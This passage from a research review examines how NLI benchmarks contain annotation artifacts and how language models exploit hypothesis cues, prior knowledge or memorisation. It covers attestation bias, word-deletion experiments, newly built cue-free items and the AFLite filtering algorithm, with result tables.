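Large language models bring knowledge of this kind from pretraining and can use it on benchmarks they never trained on. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) first asked three models, without showing them a premise, whether each Levy/Holt hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the predicate of each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail "George Bush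 is a politician from Texas". Nearly every "entailment" answer on the new pairs is therefore an error, although a hand check found that 9.6% of the pairs were accidental entailments. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to make this error when they had called the hypothesis true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias.

The bias can make a model look much better or worse than it is. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the original pairs when its judgment of whether the hypothesis was true matched the right answer, and 10.8 when it did not. Replacing names with placeholders such as "location X" narrowed the gap, with scores of 67.1 and 18.8. The effect varies by dataset, and on RTE-1 PaLM dropped only from 87.1 to 83.4.

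A word-count probe has no basis for flagging "Google owns YouTube", because the sentence contains no giveaway word. A language model can still label it entailed from memory, whatever the premise. A pretrained model used as the probe may catch such items, but it also flags items only because their hypotheses are true.

Newer models still showed the bias in 2025, when Cheng, Li and colleagues repeated the random-premise test in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model answered "entailment" for hypotheses it called true than for the rest. An unbiased model would score zero.

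| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The fine-tuning data consisted of valid inferences about events that never happened, such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entailing "Steve Jobs died in London". The model can't answer these from memory, so it has to use the premise.

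Tests from 2026 mostly use syllogisms, where researchers can vary validity and believability separately. One shared task, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), has 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid logic and believable or unbelievable conclusions. The organisers score each system partly on its content effect, which is how much believability sways its answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, but warns that the ranking metric is so sensitive on a small sample that it can penalise accurate systems too heavily.

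Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help. In an example from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the model accepted the conclusion "No birds are cows", although the premises established only that some mammals aren't birds. Its written reasoning ended up justifying prior knowledge about cows. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) reports that the relation between a model's internal representations of validity and plausibility predicts the size of its content effect, the influence of plausibility on its judgments of validity. Vectors that separate the two representations reduce this effect.

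Longer reasoning may work better than a prompt. *DERELAB* (2026) tested a related bias, keeping an earlier conclusion when new evidence goes against it. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Qwen3-32B with extended thinking showed almost none on default reasoning, where a rule holds until an exception turns up. This result covers one model and one kind of reasoning, so it is only weak evidence that longer reasoning removes the bias. The attestation figures for 2025 come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

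### How models solve flagged items

If the hypothesis alone reveals the label, a model given both sentences could ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models do this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI items that a simple classifier, either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a fastText model given both sentences, had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise by hand to change the label, without changing the hypothesis. In one item, the premise describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

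A model that took its answer from the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. The standard RoBERTa, trained on complete SNLI pairs, got about 73% of the 300 rewritten items right, compared with 91% on the SNLI test set. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six label changes, but only 42% on changes from neutral to entailment. Perhaps it still treated the motives and details typical of neutral hypotheses as unsupported additions, even after the premise confirmed them. Srikanth and Rudinger found similar accuracy, about 75%, on 300 items from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

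The model clearly used the premise, but it still got a quarter of the edited items wrong, so the title's "they don't" is a little strong. As Srikanth and Rudinger say, using the premise is necessary for inference but not sufficient. The models that failed on HANS also used the premise, to check for shared words.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, compared which words a probe and a main model rely on. Their main model was BERT, trained on complete pairs, and their probes were a hypothesis-only BERT and TinyBERT. For each item that both models got right, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how far the score for the correct label fell:

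effect of a word = score with the full text − score without that word

This gives each model a list of numbers for the item, one per word. They compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and near 0 when they have little in common. Suppose that deleting each word of "He never worked" in turn lowers the probe's score by 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2, and the main model's by 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0. The probe relies almost entirely on "never", while the main model relies more on "worked", and the cosine similarity is 0.51.

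To check the cosine measure against human judgement, two annotators read 1,000 items and decided whether the models had used similar evidence. The AUC was between 0.925 and 0.974, so the cosine was almost always higher for a pair the annotators called similar than for one they called different. On MNLI, the hypothesis-only probe and the main model were both right on 5,381 items and relied on different words in 32% of them. The share was the same with TinyBERT as the probe. On FEVER, it was about a third with the claim-only probe and close to half with TinyBERT.

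Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that when the main model uses different evidence from the hypothesis-only model, it may just be using another bias. Where both models rely on "never", the main model may still have checked it against the premise, which the comparison would miss because it covers only the words of the hypothesis. So although the two models shared cues most often on contradictions, where negation is common, this doesn't prove that the main model was taking a shortcut there.

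Multiple-choice tests make it easier to see how a model reached its answer, because researchers can give a model only the options and ask it to guess the question. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it could notice that the other three don't break down, work out that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for the right reason. The toolkit has three language models answer from the options alone and guess the question. It flags an item only if they find the answer but the guessed question doesn't match the real one.

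On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models could solve 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% remained flagged after the comparison of questions. The drop may be partly due to memory, because the toolkit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that has seen an item can recall its question rather than work it out.

Removing every item that models can solve from the options alone usually lowers accuracy, which makes shortcuts look responsible for high scores. A plausible explanation is that many of these items are easy for a knowledgeable model, so removing them takes out easy questions along with shortcuts. With the stricter flags, ten language models averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items across all 12 benchmarks, and removing the flagged items left their ranking unchanged. Individual benchmarks differed in both directions. On TruthfulQA,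 the models scored 60% on flagged items and 78% on the rest, while on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, they scored 53% and 47%.

NLI has no exact counterpart to the hidden question, because thousands of premises fit a hypothesis like "Nobody is playing music". A weaker form of the lesson still applies. A correct answer from part of an item shows that this part contains information about the answer, but someone still has to find out what kind of information it is.

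### Checking the flags

The simplest test for missed cues is to train a stronger probe. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trains a word-count classifier and a fine-tuned BERT on the same hypotheses. A wide gap in accuracy between two such models suggests that some cues lie in word order or combinations of words. Adding the last noun of the premise to the input, as Feng and colleagues did, can expose some of the cues that span both sentences. The extra items that the stronger probe flags need closer inspection, though, because a pretrained encoder can also use world knowledge.

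Testing a model on items with edited premises shows whether it depends on the cue. A program can easily insert random premises, but the correct answer is then almost always "not entailed", so a model that always gives that answer would score almost perfectly. Results on these items are only meaningful alongside results on the original items. Editing by hand can produce every label, but it takes more work and may add new cues. Srikanth and Rudinger had a second person label the edited items without seeing the intended answers. They also ran fastText on both sentences of the edited SNLI items, and it scored 16%, so the edits had not introduced an obvious lexical giveaway.

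Human reading is the best way to distinguish world knowledge from writing habits and to find wrong labels. But Feng and colleagues note that an artifact is visible only across the dataset, so reading one item at a time works badly. Readers should see items in groups, sorted by label and by whether the probe was right, as Poliak and colleagues did when they tested whether bad grammar in FN+ correlated with the labels.

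To catch rare flaws, *BenchMarker* sampled up to ten flagged and ten unflagged items per benchmark for each type of flaw. This overrepresents rare cases, so the shares have to be reweighted before they describe the whole benchmark. Random sampling within the flagged items avoids that problem but gives only rough figures. If readers judge that 20 of 100 randomly chosen flags reflect world knowledge, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

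## How models score on flagged and unflagged items

If a model takes shortcuts, it should do better on the items that a shallow probe can solve than on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues made this comparison in 2018 with DAM, ESIM and DIIN, three neural models that were then among the best on NLI. They trained each model on complete pairs from the original training sets, then scored it separately on the test items that their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly (easy) and on the others (hard). The table gives accuracy in percent.

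| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI matched, easy | MNLI matched, hard | MNLI mismatched, easy | MNLI mismatched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 | 85.2 | 58.9 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

Even DIIN, the best of the three, scored about 21 points lower on the hard SNLI items than on the easy ones. On matched MNLI, the gap was 23.5 points. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on annotation artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

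"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" also attributes most of the models' success to the easy items. That is accurate mostly because most of the test set is easy. On SNLI, easy items make up 67% of the test set and about 72% of DIIN's correct answers. A model that copied the classifier's predictions would get every hard item wrong. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it was clearly doing something the classifier could not do.

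### Why easy items might be easier anyway

A hypothesis that contains a cue can also be simple to judge. Gururangan and colleagues note that easy items include real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". That step is probably easier than most for a model that compares the two sentences properly, so such a model could score higher on the easy group without using shortcuts.

The easy and hard groups may differ in more than strong cues. By the earlier estimate, the classifier got about 43% of the easy items in matched MNLI right by luck, and a lucky item with no useful cue should be as difficult as a hard one. If DIIN had got 64.1% of the lucky items right, as it did with the hard ones, and every other easy item, it would have scored 85% on the easy group, but it scored 87.6%. Either many lucky items have weak cues that helped DIIN, or something else makes the hard items harder,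 such as cues that point to the wrong label.

*Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018) compares the hard SNLI items with the whole test set. Hard pairs contain antonyms slightly more often (10% against 9%) and pronouns slightly less often (30% against 33%). These differences are statistically significant but look much too small to explain a 20-point gap. Wrong labels don't seem to explain it either. In a sample of 527 pairs, Vu and colleagues judged 16% of the contradiction labels wrong, but only 10% of those on hard items.

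The gap narrowed as models improved. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) reports that BERT scored 90.5% on the SNLI test set and 80.5% on its hard part, which implies about 95% on the easy part. The researchers also trained BERT to give less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model could solve. Their best method for SNLI raised accuracy on the hard items to 83.0% but lowered it by one point on the whole test set. If reliance on hypothesis cues caused most of the gap, this training might have closed more of it, though the method may just be weak. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues think the features a hypothesis-only model uses can include information that a full model needs.

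Large language models that haven't been fine-tuned on the task also score higher on easy items than on hard ones. On Ignatev and colleagues' samples of about 280 easy and 280 hard SNLI items, GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the easy items and 85.6% on the hard ones, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 98.9% and 83.1%. Ignatev and colleagues note that this comparison doesn't show how much a model depends on the hypothesis, because a model may use an informative premise even when it doesn't need one. They therefore replaced every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa then recovered the original label for 51.4% of the easy items and 28.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 33%. Its score on the easy items shows that it had learned hypothesis cues, but it also lost almost half of its accuracy on those items, so it had normally been using their premises, as Srikanth and Rudinger found with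 edited premises.

Equal scores on both groups would be just as hard to interpret, because a model could get them by using cues that a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect. Feng and colleagues showed that hard items contain some of these cues. A gap is a reason to suspect that a model uses shortcuts, but testing this requires changing the items.

### Removing words from the items

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) changed test items by deleting whole classes of words from both sentences, including words a reader would need. BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI fell only from 83.7% to 69.8% when the test items had no nouns. On the first round of ANLI, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7%. Talman and colleagues took the small loss on MNLI as a sign of cues in the data.

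Some of the remaining words still carry meaning, however. In one MNLI pair that BERT labelled correctly, the premise had become "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a." A person could correctly guess contradiction from "not all" and "every single". In another, the premise was "In the other, the beat the" and the hypothesis "The are a better". BERT correctly answered neutral, though it is hard to see how anyone could infer that from the meaning.

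In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments with eight large language models, because such models may have been trained on the benchmarks and could recognize a damaged item from memory. They ran four open models themselves (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3, a family whose pretraining data is public) and used the other four (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7) through a cloud service. Grok 4.7 always reasons before it answers, while the other seven answered directly. For comparison, they also tested fine-tuned encoders, including RoBERTa, and came within 0.6 points of the older MNLI results.

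To compare models that start from different scores, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (*s* on changed items − *c*) / (*s* on complete items − *c*)

Here *s* is the model's score and *c* is the score expected from guessing, which is one third when there are three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on complete MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns, so R is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72. A model whose score doesn't drop has an R of 100, and one whose score drops to the guessing level has an R of 0.

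Raw accuracy can make the loss look too large, because damaged text pushes language models towards a single answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 96% of MNLI items. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis average each answer's score over all items and subtract that average before picking the highest-scoring answer. If a model favors "neutral" on every item, the subtraction cancels that preference and leaves the differences between items. The correction raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI without nouns from 22% to 49%. They could not apply it to Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7 because they had no answer scores for those models.

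The table gives accuracy on complete items, then R for three kinds of damage. Each cell lists the MNLI figure first and the average of the three ANLI rounds second. A dash means the paper does not report that figure.

| Model | Accuracy, complete items | R without nouns | R without the premise | R with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 / 56.1 | 72 / 24 | – | – |
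| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 / 61.6 | 70 / 19 | 39 / 30 | 38 / 8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 / 51.4 | 68 / 14 | 32 / 24 | 33 / 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 / 75.2 | 63 / 29 | 27 / 15 | 34 / 17 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 / 55.6 | 47 / 25 | 17 / 32 | 30 / 23 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 / 71.4 | 56 / 26 | 26 / 37 | 31 / 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 / 57.7 | 49 / 25 | 29 / 33 | 37 / 23 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 / 63.6 | 36 / 23 | – | – |
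| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 / 77.9 | 43 / 38 | – | – |

Every model that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI when the nouns are removed, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference to the share a model keeps. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one scores ten points higher than the smaller on complete ANLI items, yet they keep almost the same share of their MNLI performance. Showing the OLMo models five examples without nouns before each question helped no more than showing five ordinary examples.

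Grok 4.7 is the exception, because it keeps nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. It was tested on only 400 items per task, so its MNLI accuracy has a margin of error of more than four points. It is also the only reasoning model in the study.

Something other than shortcuts could also explain the contrast between the benchmarks. ANLI premises are mostly Wikipedia passages, and the inferences may depend more on names and other nouns. In the column for missing premises, however, Muse Glimmer, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro keep a larger share of their performance on ANLI than on MNLI. They may be judging hypotheses about Wikipedia topics from prior knowledge, which McKenna and colleagues found language models rely on.

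### Which items lose more

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then sorted the items with a hypothesis-only logistic regression. It labelled 54.3% of MNLI correctly and between 42.0% and 43.1% of each ANLI round. On complete MNLI items, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the easy ones and 87.4% on the hard ones, a modest gap of about 6 points. DIIN's gap was 23.5 points, but the two studies used different classifiers and different MNLI items.

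They were more interested in how much accuracy drops on each group when words are removed. If cues sustain a model's accuracy on damaged text, accuracy should drop less on easy items than on hard ones as long as the cues remain, and this advantage should vanish when the cues are removed too.

Three of the four open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models, behave in this way on MNLI. Removing nouns lowered scores on the easy items by 7.5 points less than on the hard ones for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 less for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 less for Qwen. For the OLMo models, the differences were 10.2 and 6.7 points with the words shuffled, and 18.1 and 17.0 points without the premise. The premise result is less surprising, because the easy items are by definition those that a classifier solves without a premise. It does suggest that models not fine-tuned on MNLI respond to some of the same cues as the classifier.

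The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, with the easy items losing 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones. Keeping only nouns and verbs is the only kind of damage in this comparison that deletes function words such as "no", "not" and "never", which are among the strongest cues for contradiction in MNLI.

Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes adjectives and other adverbs as well as negation, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that negation is responsible. The results for other combinations help a little. The study's standard word classes count "not" and "never" as adverbs. When adverbs were kept along with nouns and verbs, the four open models retained 19 to 24 points more of their MNLI performance, but only 1 to 5 points more on ANLI. Keeping adjectives instead helped on both benchmarks, by 16 to 19 points on MNLI and 5 to 15 on ANLI. Adverbs therefore seem to play a role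 on MNLI that they don't play on ANLI. Some of that role is ordinary meaning, since "not" often does determine the label.

The other models do not fit the pattern on MNLI. Muse Glimmer showed the advantage for easy items only when the researchers removed verbs or shuffled the words. GPT-4o showed the reverse when they removed nouns, losing 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a reliable difference only without the premise (7.9 points), and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed none. The hosted models were tested on a sample of at most 2,000 MNLI items, so small effects could go unnoticed, but this can't explain why GPT-4o's difference has the opposite sign. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the hosted models may use cues that the classifier does not capture, such as word overlap. They also say they can't rule out that these models memorised MNLI.

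Their classifier probably also flags too few items. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) reports that T5-XXL, a much larger fine-tuned model, reached 64.2% on MNLI and 52.6% on ANLI from the hypothesis alone, about ten points above the logistic regression on each. Many items in the hard group must therefore contain information about the label that a simple classifier misses, which would tend to shrink any measured difference between the groups. Some of the extra ten points may come from T5-XXL's world knowledge.

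### Memorisation as a rival explanation

MNLI has been online for years, so its items and labels may be in a language model's training data. If models keep their accuracy on damaged items because they memorized the originals, their accuracy should fall less on familiar items than on unfamiliar ones.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public pretraining data for 13-word runs from the benchmarks. They found matches for 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI and 71% in the second, but for only 21% of MNLI premises. Memorizing the text would therefore help models more on ANLI, where they lose the most. They also compared items whose premises they had found with the rest, for four open models, four datasets and five kinds of damage. Seven of the 80 comparisons had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, with effects in both directions, and about four would do so by chance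 if there were no effect.

In another test, Qwen had to fill in a masked word. On tasks that use two sentences, it got 43% to 70% of the words exactly right. This rate overstates Qwen's knowledge of the benchmarks, because in most of these cases the missing word also occurred in the other sentence and Qwen could copy it. When the researchers masked only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and Qwen recovered ANLI words about as often as MNLI words.

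The search covered the previous OLMo version's training data and could not detect paraphrased or reformatted copies. That data is only a stand-in for the training data of Qwen and Muse Glimmer, which is not public. More importantly, a model trained on a premise from Wikipedia may not have seen the hypothesis or its label. Too few hypotheses appeared in the data (10 to 18 per task) to compare familiar ones with unfamiliar ones.

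### New items that no model had seen

To get around this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. The premises come from Wikipedia articles and current-events pages written after September 1, 2026. Two language models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each premise in two styles. For the MNLI style, they received MNLI's original instructions and examples from its training set. For the cue-free style, the instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only items where every label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. This left 168 MNLI-style items, 148 cue-free items and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

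The styles differ as planned. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly and 41.9% of the cue-free items. Since 41.9% is somewhat above the 33% expected from random guessing, a few weak cues probably remain in the cue-free items.

Each cell in the table gives the figure for MNLI-style items first and cue-free items second, except in the last column, which covers only MNLI-style items. That column shows how many more points models lost on hard items than on easy ones when nouns were removed.

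| Model | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs | Accuracy, complete items | Extra loss on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 | 100.0 / 97.3 | 16.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 | 99.4 / 98.0 | 10.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 | 98.2 / 94.6 | 17.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 | 98.8 / 98.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 | 98.2 / 94.6 | 17.1 |
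| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 | 99.4 / 96.6 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 50 / 42 | – | 98.2 / 93.9 | 22.7 |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. Within the MNLI style, models lost 11 to 28 points more on hard items than on easy ones, and the confidence interval excludes zero for every model except OLMo 3 32B. GPT-4o and Grok 4.7 also showed this pattern, though they had not on MNLI.

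These items were new, so no model could have memorized them. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the new items in the MNLI style than on MNLI, whereas they should have kept less if memorization were what protects accuracy on MNLI. Subject matter cannot explain the difference between the styles either, because both used the same premises.

Language models, however, write more predictable hypotheses than people do. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* found that a Naive Bayes classifier using only ten words as features passed 60% accuracy on hypotheses written by language models but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI's human-written ones. The new items may therefore exaggerate how much cues help a model on MNLI, and memory could still contribute a little to its score there.

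Qwen's results show why scores on complete items can hide the use of cues. Qwen got every MNLI-style item right, so it had no gap between easy and hard items. When nouns were removed, its accuracy fell 16 points more on hard items than on easy ones. It also scored 97.3% on cue-free items, so it can judge a hypothesis when the well-known cues are missing. The other models scored between 93% and 98% on those items. These models evidently can both use cues and draw the inference, and a correct answer to an ordinary MNLI item does not show which ability produced it.

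The new set is small, and most of its items have a label from only one volunteer. None of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and they spent a median of 21 seconds per item. Keeping only the items where the volunteer agreed with the intended label favors clear cases, so scores above 93% are little evidence that models can handle difficult inferences. The hard group in the MNLI style has only 58 items. All eight models answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than eight separate experiments would be. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which might help a model when only nouns and verbs remain.

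### A benchmark that models can answer from knowledge

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested five of the models and Llama-3.3-70B on BioASQ, a benchmark of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. They used its 1,519 yes/no questions and damaged only the passages. The question serves as the hypothesis, but its wording reveals little about the answer. A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5% on the newest test sets, just below the majority baseline of 64.9%.

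When the evidence is damaged, the models answer "yes" far too often, so the researchers measured AUC. This is the chance that a model scores "yes" higher for a random question whose answer is "yes" than for a random question whose answer is "no". With no evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. With only the nouns and verbs of the passages, they kept 83% to 96%, compared with 38% to 47% on MNLI.

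A model can thus still perform well on damaged input even when the question's wording gives almost no clue to the answer. This is probably because it learned the biomedical facts in training, rather than because it memorized the benchmark. On BioASQ's factoid questions, which ask for a specific fact, models kept a similar share of their performance without evidence on older questions and on questions published after their training data ended.

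## How flagged items are filtered out of a benchmark

Benchmark builders can filter a dataset by deleting the items a probe has flagged as easy, but a single round of filtering can replace one shortcut with another. In MNLI, 79% of the training hypotheses that contain "never" are contradictions. Suppose a sample of 1,000 such hypotheses has 790 contradictions, 105 entailments and 105 neutral items. A probe that relies on "never" alone predicts contradiction every time and is right 790 times. Deleting those 790 items leaves 210 hypotheses with "never", none of which is a contradiction, so the word now rules out that label.

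A good filter would have deleted 685 of the contradictions and kept 105, leaving the three labels equally common. It can reach that balance only by deleting a batch, retraining the probe on the remaining items and scoring them again. Brown and colleagues give the same reason for repeating these steps, that each removal changes which other items are predictable and can create new artifacts.

### How AFLite works

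The best-known iterative filter is AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering). *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to clean a large set of pronoun puzzles. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then worked out the theory and applied the filter to SNLI and MNLI.

The aim is to find the part of a dataset that a simple classifier can predict least well. Let *D* be the whole dataset, *S* a subset of it, and *n* the smallest size we would accept. Among all subsets with at least *n* items, we want the one with the lowest

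R(*S*) = average accuracy on a random held-out part of *S*, after training on the rest of *S*

Le Bras and colleagues call R the representation bias, because it depends on how the classifier represents the items. Finding the best subset exactly is hopeless. With eight items and a minimum of five there are 93 subsets to compare, and with half a million items there are far too many to list. But accuracy is an average over items, so R can be split into one number per item:

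R(*S*) = (1 / |*S*|) × sum of score(*i*) over all items *i* in *S*

Here |*S*| is the number of items in *S*, and score(*i*) is the predictability score, the chance that a classifier trained without item *i* labels it correctly. High-scoring items raise R the most, so AFLite deletes them first:

1. Train a large model on a random sample of the data, then set that sample aside. Run the model on every other item and save the numbers from its last layer before the output. This list of numbers is the item's embedding, and it stays frozen from here on.
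2. Split the items at random into a training part of *t* items and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings of the training part and record its predictions for the held-out part. Do this *m* times with new random splits.
3. Compute each item's score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the *k* items with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below a threshold τ.
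5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than *k* items reach the threshold, or when only *n* items remain.

The held-out predictions serve the same purpose as cross-fitting. The method is greedy because it deletes items without accounting for how each deletion will change the scores of the others. Those changes appear only in the next round.

### One round on eight items

Suppose the embedding of each premise-hypothesis pair is a single number that happens to be high when the hypothesis contains a negation or describes inactivity. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. The table below shows an invented set of four contradictions and four entailments, with the premises left out to save space.

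| Hypothesis | Label | Embedding | Score, round one | Score, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is outside. | Contradiction | 92 | 1.00 | deleted |
| There are no children here. | Contradiction | 71 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The man is asleep. | Contradiction | 55 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The woman is on a bus. | Contradiction | 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A person is outdoors. | Entailment | 3 | 1.00 | deleted |
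| Some people are playing. | Entailment | 14 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The street isn't crowded. | Entailment | 41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Nobody is on the stage. | Entailment | 68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The classifier averages the embeddings of the training items with each label, then gives a held-out item the label whose average is closer. Suppose we hold out "The man is asleep" and "The street isn't crowded". The remaining contradictions average 58.3 and the remaining entailments average 28.3. The first item's embedding is 55, which is closer to the contradiction average, and the second's is 41, which is closer to the entailment average, so the classifier labels both correctly.

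Holding out one item of each label gives 16 possible splits, and each item is held out in four of them. AFLite would draw splits at random, but here we can use all 16. Five items score 1.00. With a slice size *k* of two and a threshold of 0.75, AFLite deletes two of the five. The published algorithm has no rule for breaking ties, so suppose it deletes the two most extreme, at 92 and 3.

Round two uses nine splits of the six remaining items. "There are no children here" drops from 1.00 to 0.33 because the cue that revealed its label has almost disappeared. "The street isn't crowded" rises to 1.00 and is the only item above the threshold. Since one item is fewer than *k*, AFLite deletes it and stops with five items. The contradictions among them now average 46 and the entailments 41, compared with 57.5 and 31.5 at the start.

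A single pass with the same threshold would have removed all five items that scored 1.00 in round one. The three remaining items would be a contradiction at 12 and entailments at 41 and 68, so a high number would now indicate entailment, which is the same problem as with "never". The toy scores vary more than real ones would, because holding out one item from such a small set noticeably shifts the average for its label.

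### What AFLite did to SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI using embeddings from RoBERTa-large, which they had first trained on a random tenth of the training data. Each round used 64 random splits with 50,000 training items each, and deleted up to 10,000 items using a threshold of 0.75. This left 92,000 of the original 550,000 training items. At 10,000 deletions per round, that takes at least 40 rounds and more than 2,500 classifiers, which is practical only because the embeddings stay frozen and the classifiers are linear.

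The table gives development-set accuracy in percent. Its middle column is a control for size, with 92,000 items drawn at random.

| Model | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 | AFLite's 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| ESIM with ELMo embeddings | 88.7 | 86.0 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| Word-label PMI only | 54.5 | 52.0 | 41.9 |
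| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa's score fell by 30 points, and the smaller training set can account for less than five of them. BERT and ESIM were not used to choose which items to delete, and their scores fell even more. The hypothesis-only score also fell a long way, to 48.5%, but this is hard to compare with the usual chance level of one third because filtering left many more neutral items than contradictions.

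Le Bras and colleagues computed the human figures from the five labels that SNLI's original annotators gave each development item, not by testing people on the filtered set. Those five votes also set the official label, which presumably makes the figures slightly too high. Human accuracy still fell by 10 points after filtering. If AFLite had deleted only items with shortcuts, people would have little reason to do worse on the rest, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that it may also delete genuinely easy items. Filtering worked better in this respect for WinoGrande, where people scored 94.0% on the filtered puzzles and RoBERTa scored 79.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

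The text of *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* reports that filtering lowered RoBERTa's score on MNLI from over 90% to 66.2%. The paper's table instead lists 66.2% for QNLI, a question-answering benchmark, and 77.7% for MNLI. The text is probably right, because the BERT score listed beside the 66.2% is 86.6% before filtering, which is close to the 84% that other researchers measured on MNLI.

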